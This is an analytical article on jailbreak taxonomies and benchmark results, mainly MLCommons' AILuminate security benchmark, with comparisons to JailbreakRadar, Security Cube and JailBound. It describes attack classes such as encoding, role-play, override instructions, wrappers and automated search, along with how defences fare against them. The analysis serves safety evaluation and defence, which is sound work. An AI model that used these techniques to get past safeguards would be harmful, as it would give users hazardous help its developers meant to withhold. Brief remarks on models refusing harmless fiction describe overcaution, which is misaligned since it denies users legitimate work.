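Perturbation has four leaves. Suppose a reader wants to ask the library chatbot the forbidden question, "How does the novel end?" One leaf covers small edits to characters, such as "h0w does the n0vel end". Another covers local rewording, such as "What becomes of everyone in the last chapter?" In both cases the reader is asking the same question and hopes to get past a filter that looks for certain words.

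The other two leaves contain the reusable versions. Adversarial triggers are strings that an attacker finds by repeatedly querying models and then attaches to many different requests. In paraphrase-based transfer, the attacker looks for ways of rephrasing that work across a large set of requests.

Encoding Abuse covers attacks that change how text is represented. For encoding and Unicode tricks, SoK lists lowest-level categories for ASCII encoding, Base64 and similar codes, and Unicode features such as invisible characters and marks that reverse text direction. Wrappers leave the words readable but put them in a data format such as JSON, or in a rigid layout that steers how the answer begins and ends.

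Overt Carriers are undisguised attacks. The attacker may tell the model that its rules no longer apply, give it an unrestricted character to play, or ask for two answers under two sets of rules. Composition and Ordering covers attacks that rely on how content is arranged. A harmful question may follow a page of innocent context, alternate with harmless passages, or be split into pieces for the model to put together.

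Each mechanism in the published tree also has a prevalence value, its relative share of the evidence the team collected. If half the evidence concerned role-play, that would show that people write about role-play a lot, but not that half of real attackers use it, let alone that it works. A benchmark that sampled attacks in proportion to prevalence would reproduce the lopsided test set that the taxonomy was meant to replace.

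The team sorts mechanisms into three tiers to decide which attacks to run. The benchmark reports results on Tier 1 attacks, while Tiers 2 and 3 support wider research and later expansion. Some selection is necessary because each mechanism can be worded in an enormous number of ways and careful implementation takes time.

It does weaken the claim to coverage. Version 1.0 aimed to cover at least one leaf in each of the eight categories and implemented twelve attacks. Each attack belongs to one leaf, so at least five of the seventeen leaves had no attack.

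### A story in Morse code

The one-leaf rule is harder to apply when a prompt does two things at once. For example, the reader might ask the library chatbot to write a scene in which a librarian tells a friend how the novel ends, and send the whole request in Morse code.

The prompt is an obvious candidate for Encoding Abuse. Its fictional scene could also place it in either of two other families. If the chatbot has to play the librarian, the prompt looks like role-play, which belongs under Overt Carriers. If the scene is only an innocent setting for the question, the prompt looks like context framing, which belongs under Composition and Ordering. So the prompt could fit in three of the four families before anyone considers how it works.

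To settle such cases, Maple and colleagues assign a prompt to its dominant mechanism, meaning the main way in which the unsafe request gets past the safeguards. They also say that membership in a class depends only on the observable properties of the prompt. For the story in Morse code, these two instructions conflict. A labeller can see both the code and the story, but can't see which of them gets past the safeguards. Finding out means sending the chatbot all four versions of the request. Four imaginary chatbots might respond like this:

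| | Plain request | Story only | Morse only | Story in Morse | Dominant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Fiction |
| Chatbot B | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Encoding |
| Chatbot C | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | None, because the attack needs both |
| Chatbot D | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers | None, because either is enough |

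The prompt is the same in every row, so a fixed label will be wrong for some of these chatbots. No label is right for C and D, and the taxonomy leaves prompts in which no mechanism clearly dominates for a later extension.

If the guide included a rule to label each attack by its outermost layer, labellers would agree and the statistics would be reproducible. Here that layer is the Morse code, since the chatbot has to decode the message before it can reach the story. But the label would reflect the rule rather than the cause of the failure, so anyone who used it to repair chatbot A would work on decoding when the weakness was to fictional framing.

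*AI Security Leaderboard* avoids the choice by recording every technique in an attack. It separates core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone, from transformations, which change the content, for example by encoding it. The Morse code would then be a transformation applied to the story.

R3 is much easier to satisfy when building a test set than when sorting attacks that somebody else wrote. MLCommons seldom has trouble classifying prompts in its own benchmark, because its team picks an attack, assigns it to a leaf, and then applies it to plain requests. If the attack consists of writing things in Morse code, every resulting prompt belongs under encoding. Classification is harder when a published attack combines several tricks, or when a company wants to classify the jailbreaks its users have been trying.

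### Mechanisms or forms of text?

Whether the MLCommons taxonomy classifies attacks by mechanism depends on what "mechanism" means. If it means what the attacker did to the prompt, most of its categories qualify, but two, both involving automation, don't quite fit.

Suppose a reader rewrites the forbidden question by hand as "What becomes of everyone in the last chapter?" Later, a program searching for wordings that work on many requests produces the same sentence. Maple and colleagues separate plain from transfer perturbations by how and why somebody made them, so the two identical sentences go in different categories, and no labeller could tell them apart from the text. Prompt optimisation and search raises the same difficulty, and *SoK* leaves it out of its map of attacks on the grounds that it is a search method.

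These categories capture a useful difference in the attacker's effort. A defence that copes with a hand-typed misspelling may still fail against a string found through a long automated search, so a tester should try both. But a second label could record that difference without splitting identical prompts between classes.

The paper also hints at a stronger sense of "mechanism". It says the taxonomy sorts attacks by how prompts manipulate the model's behaviour, and it explains why perturbations should work. Small edits can change how software splits a word into pieces, and rewording can defeat a classifier that depends on particular phrases. These explanations are plausible, but the taxonomy doesn't consistently follow them.

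The taxonomy puts two similar tricks in different categories. Replacing one letter of a forbidden word with a lookalike from another alphabet counts as a character-level edit, under Perturbation, while inserting an invisible character into the word falls under Encoding Abuse. Both tricks change the word so that a simple filter misses it but the model can still read it. SoK treats character edits and invisible characters as forms of a single technique.

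The reverse happens in the Encoding Abuse family, which includes both Base64 and data wrappers. Both attacks change the format of the prompt, but Base64 hides every word of the request, while a wrapper leaves the words readable. A filter that checks for certain words could therefore catch the wrapped request and miss the encoded one.

So the four families are mostly forms of text, and some also come with a theory of how the attack works. Other researchers have been more explicit about sorting attacks by their text. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) classifies techniques by the level of language they work on, from spelling and vocabulary through grammar to meaning and use in context. It classifies the attacker's intended harm separately.

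Sorting attacks by form is reasonable for a benchmark that many organisations have to use, because a labeller can see from the prompt alone whether it contains Base64. But attacks in the same class may succeed for different reasons. Version 1.0 already relies on attacks in a class being roughly interchangeable. Maple and colleagues report that when an attack produces an invalid prompt, the team substitutes a prompt made with a different attack from the same class. If one of those attacks works far more often than the other, the substitution changes the score.

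## What the MLCommons benchmark found, class by class

MLCommons has run its jailbreak benchmark twice. Version 0.5 came out in October 2025, before the taxonomy existed, and version 1.0 followed in October 2026 with attacks from all eight categories.

### Version 0.5

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,200 seed prompts covering twelve hazards. They came from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, which tests how models respond to harmful requests without any attack. According to MLCommons, each model first answered the seeds, and an evaluator labelled every answer as violating or non-violating. An attack generator then turned each seed into several attacked prompts. The same model answered these, and the same evaluator labelled the answers.

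The Resilience Gap is the difference between the two non-violating rates (NVR):

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Across 39 text models, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% normally to 60.07% under attack, a gap of 19.8 points. This is almost the same as MLCommons' hypothetical example of a model whose safe rate falls from 80% to 60%.

Subtracting the baseline is useful because some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack. If a model complies with 30% of plain harmful requests and 32% of attacked ones, the attacks add little to the problem it already has. But the difference is a net figure, because an attack can turn a refusal into an answer or confuse a model that would otherwise have complied. Goel and colleagues therefore also propose counting the changes in each direction.

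Every one of the 39 models did worse under attack, and 35 of them dropped at least one grade on a five-step scale. The damage was fairly even across hazards, with eleven of the twelve within six points of the average. It varied much more across attacks, which Goel and colleagues identified only by number. The effect ranged from large for Tactics 1 and 2 to almost none for Tactic 19. Every tactic except Tactic 1 made at least one model safer.

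The overall score gave each tactic equal weight, so weak tactics lowered the average effect. Goel and colleagues concluded that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics". But because the tactics were identified only by number, readers couldn't tell whether the strong ones had anything in common.

### What changed in version 1.0

For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues chose attacks using the categories they had built in February by sorting published attacks. They also chose the seeds and models more carefully.

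The MLCommons team ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts through 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. For each hazard, they then took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had handled safely. Two reviewers picked 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform, which gave 264 seeds across eleven hazards. The team left out the twelfth hazard, specialised advice, because the safety standard requires only a disclaimer there, and someone who jailbreaks a model is already ignoring disclaimers.

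This procedure finds requests that models usually refuse but sometimes don't, so an attack has refusals to overcome. It also makes the baseline hard to interpret. Every seed had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of the 12 screening models (17%), but on the eight models in the actual test, the plain seeds drew unsafe responses only 11.08% of the time. For violent crime the rate was 1.56%, or three responses out of 192. Some of the unsafe responses in the screening were therefore probably flukes, or specific to the models used there.

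All eight models have open weights, so anyone can download them. Maple and colleagues ranked the models on one hosting service by recent downloads and allowed one per vendor in each size class. Three are "Accessible" models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and five are larger. The team left out closed models because it couldn't control what providers did with the prompts, and because the providers' terms of service might forbid this kind of testing. The results therefore don't cover the commercial models that FAR.AI ranks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

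The team implemented twelve attacks, but the published results leave out the only context-framing attack because the evaluator had a problem with it. The other eleven belong to seven categories. With 264 seeds and eight models, that makes about 23,000 attacked responses.

### What counts as unsafe

The evaluator scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it helps somebody carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation.

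If revealing the end of a novel counted as a hazard, a response that called spoilers shameful but named the murderer would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. A response that praised spoilers but revealed nothing could score 2 for legitimization and 0 for enablement. Both would be violations. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

This rule may affect the comparison between classes. A role-play attack often asks the model to play a character with no scruples, who may well approve of a crime without explaining how to commit it. That approval alone makes the response a violation. Base64 encoding doesn't encourage approval in the same way. Some of the difference between role-play and encoding could therefore come from the character's approval of the crime rather than from how much help the model gives. The published class scores don't separate the two.

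To check the evaluator, the team labelled 859 responses from 15 seeds, ten attacks and 12 models. Nine reviewers independently labelled 40 of these, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The nine reviewers' reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Reviewers can disagree on these two scores and still reach the same verdict, because different pairs of scores lead to the same verdict. The labelled set has no examples of two attacks that the team added later, so it can't be used to check how well the evaluator handles them.

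### Scores by class

Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain seeds to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. The averages by category were very uneven. In the table below, the last column subtracts the 11.08% baseline, which the paper doesn't do for categories:

| Category | Family | Unsafe responses | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and template jailbreaks | Overt Carriers | 35.7% | 24.6 |
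| Wrappers and schemas | Encoding Abuse | 32.8% | 21.7 |
| Direct override patterns | Overt Carriers | 12.0–14.9% | 0.9–3.8 |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | Encoding Abuse | 12.0–14.9% | 0.9–3.8 |
| Plain perturbations | Perturbation | 12.0–14.9% | 0.9–3.8 |
| Transfer text perturbations | Perturbation | 12.0–14.9% | 0.9–3.8 |

The paper plots the seventh category, prompt optimisation and search, without stating its score in the text.

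Four of the attack categories did little better than asking plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that an attack works better if it makes the request seem legitimate or gives the model a structured format for its output than if it changes the surface of the request. That fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why direct override scored so low, since telling a model to ignore its rules leaves the request readable. Perhaps direct override did badly because developers have had years to train models against it.

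The context-framing attack would have been a good test of the suggestion because it also puts a harmful request in a respectable setting, but the team had to exclude it.

The scores also cast doubt on the taxonomy's families. Encoding and wrappers both belong to Encoding Abuse, but their scores differ by at least 17.9 points, so a tester who used wrappers alone to predict the rest of the family would have been badly wrong. Role-play and direct override also share a family, and their scores differ by at least 20 points. Only the two Perturbation categories had similar scores.

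On these prompts, an attack's category predicted the chance of failure better than the hazard it targeted. Under attack, hazard scores ranged from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property, a spread of about eight points. The spread between categories was more than 20 points. This difference is the benchmark's best evidence for sorting attacks by mechanism.

The team chose seed prompts that most models refuse in every hazard, which probably made the hazards look more alike in this comparison. Unsafe response rates on the plain seeds still ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content, but the attacks made the rates more even. Violent crime had the largest increase, at 15.11 points, followed by indiscriminate weapons at 14.20. Sexual content became slightly safer under attack. Maple and colleagues reason that attacks can remove more refusals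 in the hazards that models refuse most, and that a hazard with a high baseline has less room to get worse.

### What the attack mix does to the total

The earlier example of role-play and encoded prompts used invented scores, but scores in the range that the paper reports have a similar effect. The following calculation isn't in the paper. Take one class with a score of 35.7% and another with 13%, and change only the mix:

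$$0.8 \times 35.7\% + 0.2 \times 13\% \approx 31\%$$

$$0.2 \times 35.7\% + 0.8 \times 13\% \approx 18\%$$

The published total looks much closer to what the second mix would produce. If the seventh category scored about the same as the four low ones, then role-play and wrappers made up roughly a quarter of the attacked prompts, or two or three of the eleven attacks. If they had made up six of the eleven, the overall rate would have been about 25% instead of 18.65%.

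The choice of models matters in the same way. The three Accessible models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero to bring the overall gap to 7.57. The overall gap therefore combines one group that did much worse under attack with another that, on average, hardly changed. The team had planned to test five models of each size but lost two of the ten when the hosting service changed its catalogue. With five of each and the same group averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

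Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0 as progress in safety. Almost everything that goes into the number changed between the two releases:

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, chosen to test as many as possible | 8, chosen by downloads |
| Seeds | 1,200 across 12 hazards | 264 across 11 hazards, screened for refusals |
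| Attacks | Template-based and encoding-based | 11 attacks from 7 categories |
| Evaluator | One model | A group of models working in stages |

Version 0.5 also included attacks that translate the request into another language, which the new taxonomy leaves out. Maple and colleagues point out that the gap of about 21 points for the Accessible models is close to the old result, but the two versions used different attacks and different evaluators, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

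### Class or single attack?

The eleven attacks are spread over seven categories, so at least three categories have only one attack each. (If only two did, the other five would need at least ten attacks between them, making twelve in total.) The class score in those categories is the score of that one attack. MLCommons doesn't say which categories they are.

The role-play class might contain only one attack template. If so, its 35.7% score describes that template, and we can't tell whether other role-plays work as well. Each attack already produced about 2,100 responses, so a shortage of prompts isn't the problem. More seed prompts would make the score for the same attack more precise, but they wouldn't measure the rest of its class.

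The attacks weren't typical of their classes either, because the team kept the settings that had succeeded most often on about 15 development prompts and three models. This is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it complicates comparisons between classes, because an attack with many documented settings has more chances to produce a strong one. The settings that worked best on those three models may also not be the best for the models in the final test.

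One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was also in the final test. The team discovered afterwards that one attack had used the same underlying model to write its prompts. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this model's Resilience Gap may be too high as a result. They calculate that removing the attack would lower the model's unsafe rate *R* by at most (1 − *R*)/10. If *R* were 40%, that would be six points. This limit doesn't account for any advantage the other attacks may have gained when the team tuned their settings on the model.

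Maple and colleagues describe the attacks as representative, not exhaustive. Including one leaf per category is a reasonable start to checking that no category has been forgotten. But showing that a category is a useful unit requires several attacks from that category, preferably including some the team hadn't tuned.

### Models that became safer under attack

MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models in version 0.5 did as well under attack as at baseline. In version 1.0, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, three of the eight models tested, did better under attack than at baseline. GPT-OSS 120B did slightly worse, by 3.3 points.

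Chance could explain a small part of this. Each model answered only 264 plain seeds, so a baseline unsafe rate near 11% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and a gap of 3.3 points is hard to distinguish from zero.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say they can't tell from their results which of them apply. A model may fail to understand the transformed prompt. The evaluator may fail to understand an obfuscated answer and mark it as safe. The model may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse for that reason, or it may be good at recognising the harmful request despite the transformation.

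One way to separate these would be to put harmless requests through the same attacks:

| Explanation | What should happen to a harmless request |
|---|---|
| The model can't follow the transformed prompt | It gives a confused or irrelevant answer |
| The model reacts to the style of the jailbreak | It refuses |
| The model recognises the harmful content | It answers normally |
| The evaluator can't read the answers | The model answers normally, and people find violations in the harmful set that the evaluator missed |

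This matters most for encoding. Maple and colleagues suggest that it may have scored low because models didn't understand the prompts, rather than because they refused them. In Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiment, Base64 attacks scored low on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't understand Base64.

If the code was a common one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 probably understood it, since GPT-4 could read Base64 three years earlier. A model with 7 billion parameters more plausibly did not. The encoding score could therefore combine results from small models that don't understand the request with results from large ones that understand it and refuse. A developer who concluded from the score that a small model resists encoding might find that the next, more capable version is vulnerable.

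If models are reacting to the style of a jailbreak, how many harmless requests they refuse also depends on the class. Few ordinary users have a reason to send a chatbot instructions in Base64, but many write fiction. Maple and colleagues expect that developers can train models to refuse prompts with known jailbreak features without losing much useful work. That seems more plausible for encoding than for role-play, where Claude v1.3 also turned down harmless requests.

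### How far evaluator error reaches

On the labelled responses, the evaluator missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because every observed score would then be at least 37.9%, and even role-play scored only 35.7%. Researchers therefore can't use the two rates to correct the class scores.

The same reasoning gives upper limits on the evaluator's false-flag rate, which again aren't in the paper. If the evaluator flags real violations more often than it flags responses in general, its false-flag rate was at most 18.65% across all the attacked prompts and at most 1.56% on plain requests about violent crime. On the labelled set, the rate was 37.9%. It evidently varies greatly with the kind of response, and different classes of attack produce different kinds of response.

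The estimate of the true violation rate for role-play could change considerably depending on how often the evaluator flags safe answers. Suppose the evaluator catches 83.6% of the violations among role-play answers. If it also flags 5% of the safe ones, the true violation rate behind the observed 35.7% is about 39%. If it flags 20% of them, the true rate is about 25%. Maple and colleagues say that narrative and encoded responses are particularly hard to judge, so neither figure is unreasonable.

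False flags could also inflate the Resilience Gap. If attacked prompts produce stranger answers, and the evaluator wrongly flags more of them, the gap will grow even if the model behaves no worse. An evaluator that flagged about 15% of the safe answers to attacked violent-crime prompts could produce nearly the whole 15-point gap for that hazard. False flags probably don't account for that much of the gap, since human reviewers helped check that the attacks worked when the team chose the attack settings. But neither release gives separate error rates for plain and attacked prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

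Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates aren't precise. They tuned the evaluator to miss few violations, which meant it flagged more safe responses. Goel and colleagues had faced the same trade-off. One evaluator they tried missed only 11.4% of violations but flagged 75.9% of safe responses, while another flagged only 1.3% of safe responses but missed 84.8% of violations. The evaluator they chose flagged 29.7% of safe responses, fewer than the version 1.0 evaluator did, although the two labelled sets differ and the newer one may be harder.

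MLCommons's main defence against evaluator error is that its grades are relative. It divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, so an error common to both should matter less. This probably helps to rank the models, but false flags also make them look more alike. If a reference model has a true unsafe rate of 2% and another model has 8%, an evaluator that flags 15% of safe responses and catches 83.6% of violations will produce observed rates of about 16% and 20%. The second model's true rate is four times the reference, which should earn it the lowest grade, "Poor", but its observed rate is only 1.25 times the reference, which earns it a "Good". The defence doesn't apply to the class scores, which are raw averages with no reference class to divide by.

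### What MLCommons keeps private

MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap, but it publishes scores for each hazard and attack category only as averages over all eight models. It withholds the names of the attacks, the attacked prompts, the code, the list of which attacks it applied to which seeds, and the evaluator's component models and instructions.

One reason is that attackers could use this material. Developers of open-weight models can't recall or patch copies people have already downloaded, so a published weakness may remain exploitable in those copies permanently. The other is that developers could train their models on the published prompts, or tune them to give answers the evaluator rates highly, which would raise the models' scores without making them safer.

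Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. For indiscriminate weapons, they don't expect to ever publish anything more detailed than averages over all models. For child sexual exploitation, however, child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to it. The team expects to publish those results later, but only with margins of error. It can't calculate adequate margins yet, because the evaluator gives a yes or no without any measure of confidence, and each hazard has only 24 seeds.

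The secrecy is easy to justify for prompts and code, but it removes much of the taxonomy's intended diagnostic value. A company choosing between Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't see which is weaker against role-play. Outside researchers can't check whether they would classify the attacks the same way unless MLCommons authorises them to see the material. By the time of publication, one member organisation had reviewed the attack implementations.

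Version 0.5 reported how each numbered tactic affected the models, but not which class the tactic belonged to. Version 1.0 gives the classes, but only an average for each. Publishing the number of attacks in each class, with a score for each unnamed attack, would let readers see whether attacks in the same class had similar results, and would give attackers little help.

### Plans for version 1.1

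Most of the planned changes concern measurement. MLCommons intends to collect a larger set of human labels, with a proper process for settling disagreements, and to build a new evaluator. The labels will cover responses from a wider range of models, since the team found that labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who judged it. Seeds will come from AILuminate's private prompt set instead of the public one. Before running tests, the team will compare its list of models with a record of those used to write attacks or judge answers, which should prevent another case like Qwen's.

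Better labels and a better evaluator should help explain the negative gaps. Maple and colleagues also say they may test separately whether a model refuses because of the jailbreak's style or because of the harmful request.

They do plan to add attacks in every category. If each category ends up with several attacks and MLCommons publishes their individual scores, version 1.1 could compare attacks within a class as well as between classes.

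## Other benchmarks: do attacks in one class behave alike?

MLCommons publishes one average score per class, so its results can't show whether attacks in the same class behave alike. Some other benchmarks publish a score for every attack on every model, which makes it possible to check.

If a class is real, its attacks should tend to succeed on the same models and fail on the same models. Here are invented success rates for four attacks on three versions of the library chatbot:

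| Class | Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Morse code | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Codes | Backwards spelling | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Stories | A librarian tells a friend | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Stories | A novelist writes to her editor | 60% | 10% | 60% |

To compare two attacks *a* and *b*, take the difference between their success rates *s* on each of *M* models, ignore the sign, and average:

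$$d(a,b)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|s_{a,m}-s_{b,m}\right|$$

The two codes differ by 10 points on average, as do the two stories, while a code and a story differ by 43 points. Model B's result on Morse code is therefore a good guide to its result on backwards spelling but a poor guide to its results on the stories. If attacks differed as much within classes as between them, the class labels wouldn't help predict results.

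One weakness of this measure is that two attacks that work on nearly every model will look alike even if they work for different reasons.

### Two taxonomies on the same test

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 attacks mainly by how somebody produces the prompt. Their classes are:

- human-based, meaning templates copied from a jailbreak-sharing site;
- obfuscation-based, such as translating the request into Zulu;
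- heuristic-based, in which a program searches for variations, usually of an existing template;
- feedback-based, in which each revision responds to a score or other signal from the last attempt;
- fine-tuning-based, in which the attacker trains a model to write jailbreaks;
- generation-parameter-based, which changes the model's settings and leaves the question alone.

They tested the attacks on nine models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, using 160 forbidden questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. They ran five of the attacks only on the five smaller open models.

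The other comparison comes from a 2026 survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues, which introduces a testing framework named Security Cube. The survey is also titled *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), but it is a different paper from the map of prompt-injection attacks. It defines each class by a "distinct underlying mechanism". When an attack could fit several classes, the survey classifies it by its dominant mechanism, as the MLCommons taxonomy does.

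Security Cube divides attacks into seven classes. Logprob-based attacks use the probabilities or gradients that a model exposes, and LLM-based attacks have another model write the prompt. Shuffle-based attacks make small edits to the text, while template-based attacks vary complete prompts. Flaw-based attacks exploit particular weak spots, such as poor handling of some languages. Strategy-based attacks rely on manipulation that a person designed, and multi-round attacks take place over several turns of a conversation. The survey tested 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025.

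Neither paper compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, but their tables contain the necessary numbers. The calculation below uses the 12 JailbreakRadar attacks that ran on all nine models and all 13 Security Cube attacks:

| | JailbreakRadar | Security Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, same class | 22 points | 26 points |
| Average difference, different classes | 31 points | 27 points |
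| Average error when forecasting an attack from the rest of its class | 20 points | 21 points |
| Average error when forecasting it from all the other attacks | 24 points | 18 points |

JailbreakRadar's classes carry some information about how attacks behave. The pattern is clearer with all 17 attacks and only the five smaller models, where attacks differ by 16 points within classes and 31 between them. Security Cube's classes carry almost no such information, even though they are supposed to group attacks by mechanism.

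The last two rows apply the third test for a useful classification, which is whether it helps predict held-out attacks. In JailbreakRadar, predictions based on an attack's class are slightly more accurate than predictions based on the overall average. In Security Cube, the overall average is more accurate. The test is hard for small classes because a forecast from one or three attacks is noisier than one from a dozen, but testers face the same problem when a benchmark has only one or two attacks per class.

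The averages also hide large differences between classes:

| Benchmark | Class | Attacks compared | Average success of each attack | Average difference within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | Feedback-based | 2 | 64–65% | 9 points |
| JailbreakRadar | Human-based | 3 | 43–62% | 17 points |
| JailbreakRadar | Obfuscation-based | 4 | 16–63% | 26 points |
| JailbreakRadar | Heuristic-based | 2 | 58–87% | 30 points |
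| Security Cube | LLM-based | 2 | 40–50% | 12 points |
| Security Cube | Flaw-based | 2 | 27–30% | 20 points |
| Security Cube | Shuffle-based | 2 | 18–42% | 24 points |
| Security Cube | Strategy-based | 4 | 26–67% | 29 points |

In each benchmark, the class whose attacks behave most alike consists of PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, and one other attack. The other attack is TAP in JailbreakRadar and AutoDAN-Turbo in Security Cube, and both also use a model to write the prompt. This is some evidence for a class of model-written attacks, but it comes from only two pairs of attacks.

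Two attacks in Security Cube's flaw-based class have nearly the same average success rate but differ widely on individual models. MultiJail, which uses languages other than English, succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CipherChat, which uses ciphers, succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### One misplaced attack

Most of the spread in JailbreakRadar's obfuscation class comes from DrAttack, which breaks a request into parts and substitutes harmless-looking words. The other three attacks in the class use Base64, Base64 with extra instructions, and Zulu. DrAttack differs from those three by 39 points on average, but from TAP, in the feedback-based class, by only 7.

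A likely reason is that weaker models can't decode Base64 or Zulu, as Wei and colleagues found for Base64. Those three attacks all scored under 20% on Vicuna, a small 2023 model, while DrAttack scored 85%. Chu and colleagues similarly observe that most obfuscation attacks depend on the model's abilities and that DrAttack works more widely. A class for attacks that need decoding would have excluded DrAttack.

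Moving DrAttack to the feedback-based class would cut the average difference within classes from 22 points to 14. This shows how much one label can affect the average when there are only 11 pairs of attacks from the same class. It isn't a fair test of the revised classes, because the move was chosen after the results were known.

DrAttack, PAIR and TAP may resemble each other partly because of the questions. With no attack, the questions succeeded 42% of the time overall and at least 78% of the time in each of six of the 16 categories, including political activities and impersonation. Any attack that leaves the questions in those six categories understandable will succeed on many of them, whatever its mechanism. Base64 succeeded only 16% of the time, much less often than the plain questions.

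Moving one attack to another class wouldn't make the rest of Security Cube's strategy-based class behave alike. ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a harmless task such as writing code, succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while DrAttack succeeded on 2.5%. On Qwen2.5-Max, DrAttack did better, succeeding on 49% of requests while ReNeLLM succeeded on none.

Security Cube's concentration index measures how evenly an attack's success is spread across models. It is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the attack's total success, so with ten models it ranges from 0.1, for equal success on every model, to 1, for success on only one. ReNeLLM and PAP, another strategy-based attack, both score 0.12, but on Qwen2.5-Max PAP succeeded 61.5% of the time and ReNeLLM 0%. The index doesn't capture which models an attack works on, so it can't show whether two attacks exploit the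 same weakness.

### Do defences work on whole classes?

A developer may care more about whether one defence stops two attacks than about whether the attacks have the same success rate. Chu and colleagues tested eight defences, and two of them worked much better against some classes of attack than others.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It cut the success rate of GCG, a feedback-based attack that adds an optimised string to the request, from 57% to 9%, but had no effect on the other three feedback-based attacks. It also cut the success rate of the Zulu attack from 30% to 4%, but had no effect on the other obfuscation attacks. GCG and the Zulu attack belong to different classes, but both produce improbable text.

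Prompt-Guard, a small classifier, reduced the success rates of seven attacks to 1% or less. The attacks came from three classes, but all were human-written templates or started from one. An attack's origin therefore predicted this defence's effect better than its class did. Chu and colleagues suggest that prompts derived from a small set of templates are similar enough to be easily detected. If so, the filter has learned a surface pattern and might miss attacks that use an unfamiliar template.

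DrAttack again differed from the other three obfuscation attacks when all eight defences ran together. It still succeeded 36% of the time, more than any other attack, while their success rates fell to between 2% and 6%.

Security Cube tested five defences on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and reported the share of each attack's successes that each defence removed. LlamaGuard, a filter, removed more than 94% of successes for both shuffle-based attacks on both models. In the strategy-based class, it removed more than 90% of successes for CodeAttacker, which puts the request into code, but only about a third for PAP.

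CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model, gave results that depended on the model as well:

| Strategy-based attack | Successes removed on Mistral | Successes removed on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 23% | 97% |
| CodeAttacker | 80% | 29% |
| PAP | 68% | 96% |
| ReNeLLM | 69% | 61% |

A developer who tested the repair on Llama with DrAttack would have thought the class nearly solved, while one who used CodeAttacker would have thought the opposite. For this class at least, testing a repair against one attack doesn't show how well it works against the others.

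### Writing prompts to fit a class

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used classes to produce new attacks instead of sorting existing ones. They had a model label about 100,000 examples from existing jailbreak collections, then trained another model to write a jailbreak for any combination of harm, setting and attack type. They tested 169 of the 1,080 possible combinations of 12 harms, ten settings and nine attack types.

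The nine types include persuasion, fictional or administrative scenarios, splitting a request into fragments, encryption, and forcing the model to begin its answer agreeably. One type is reserved for hybrid attacks, some of which the MLCommons taxonomy leaves out.

After generating the prompts, Wu and colleagues ran an automated search to strengthen them. They report success for seven of the types on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

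| Attack type | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Scenario | 31.6% | 52.6% |
| Code injection | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Persuasion | 27.9% | 48.8% |
| Agreeable opening | 26.5% | 46.4% |
| Obfuscation and encryption | 24.3% | 39.9% |
| Fragmentation | 16.7% | 50.0% |

The range shrinks from 26 points to 19, and fragmentation moves from last place to fourth. This may be because the search adds an optimised prefix to every prompt. A persuasion prompt with this prefix combines two mechanisms but keeps its original label.

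These figures are too uncertain for a firm ranking. The standard evaluation uses 169 prompts, or about 19 per type if spread evenly, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly 10 points. The totals also don't fit the breakdown well. The overall rate was 16.4% before the search, which is lower than the rate for any type in the table, and 71.6% after it, which is higher than any of them. To explain this gap, the two unreported types would have to make up a large share of the prompts and go from almost never working to almost always working. More probably, the table and the totals describe different samples.

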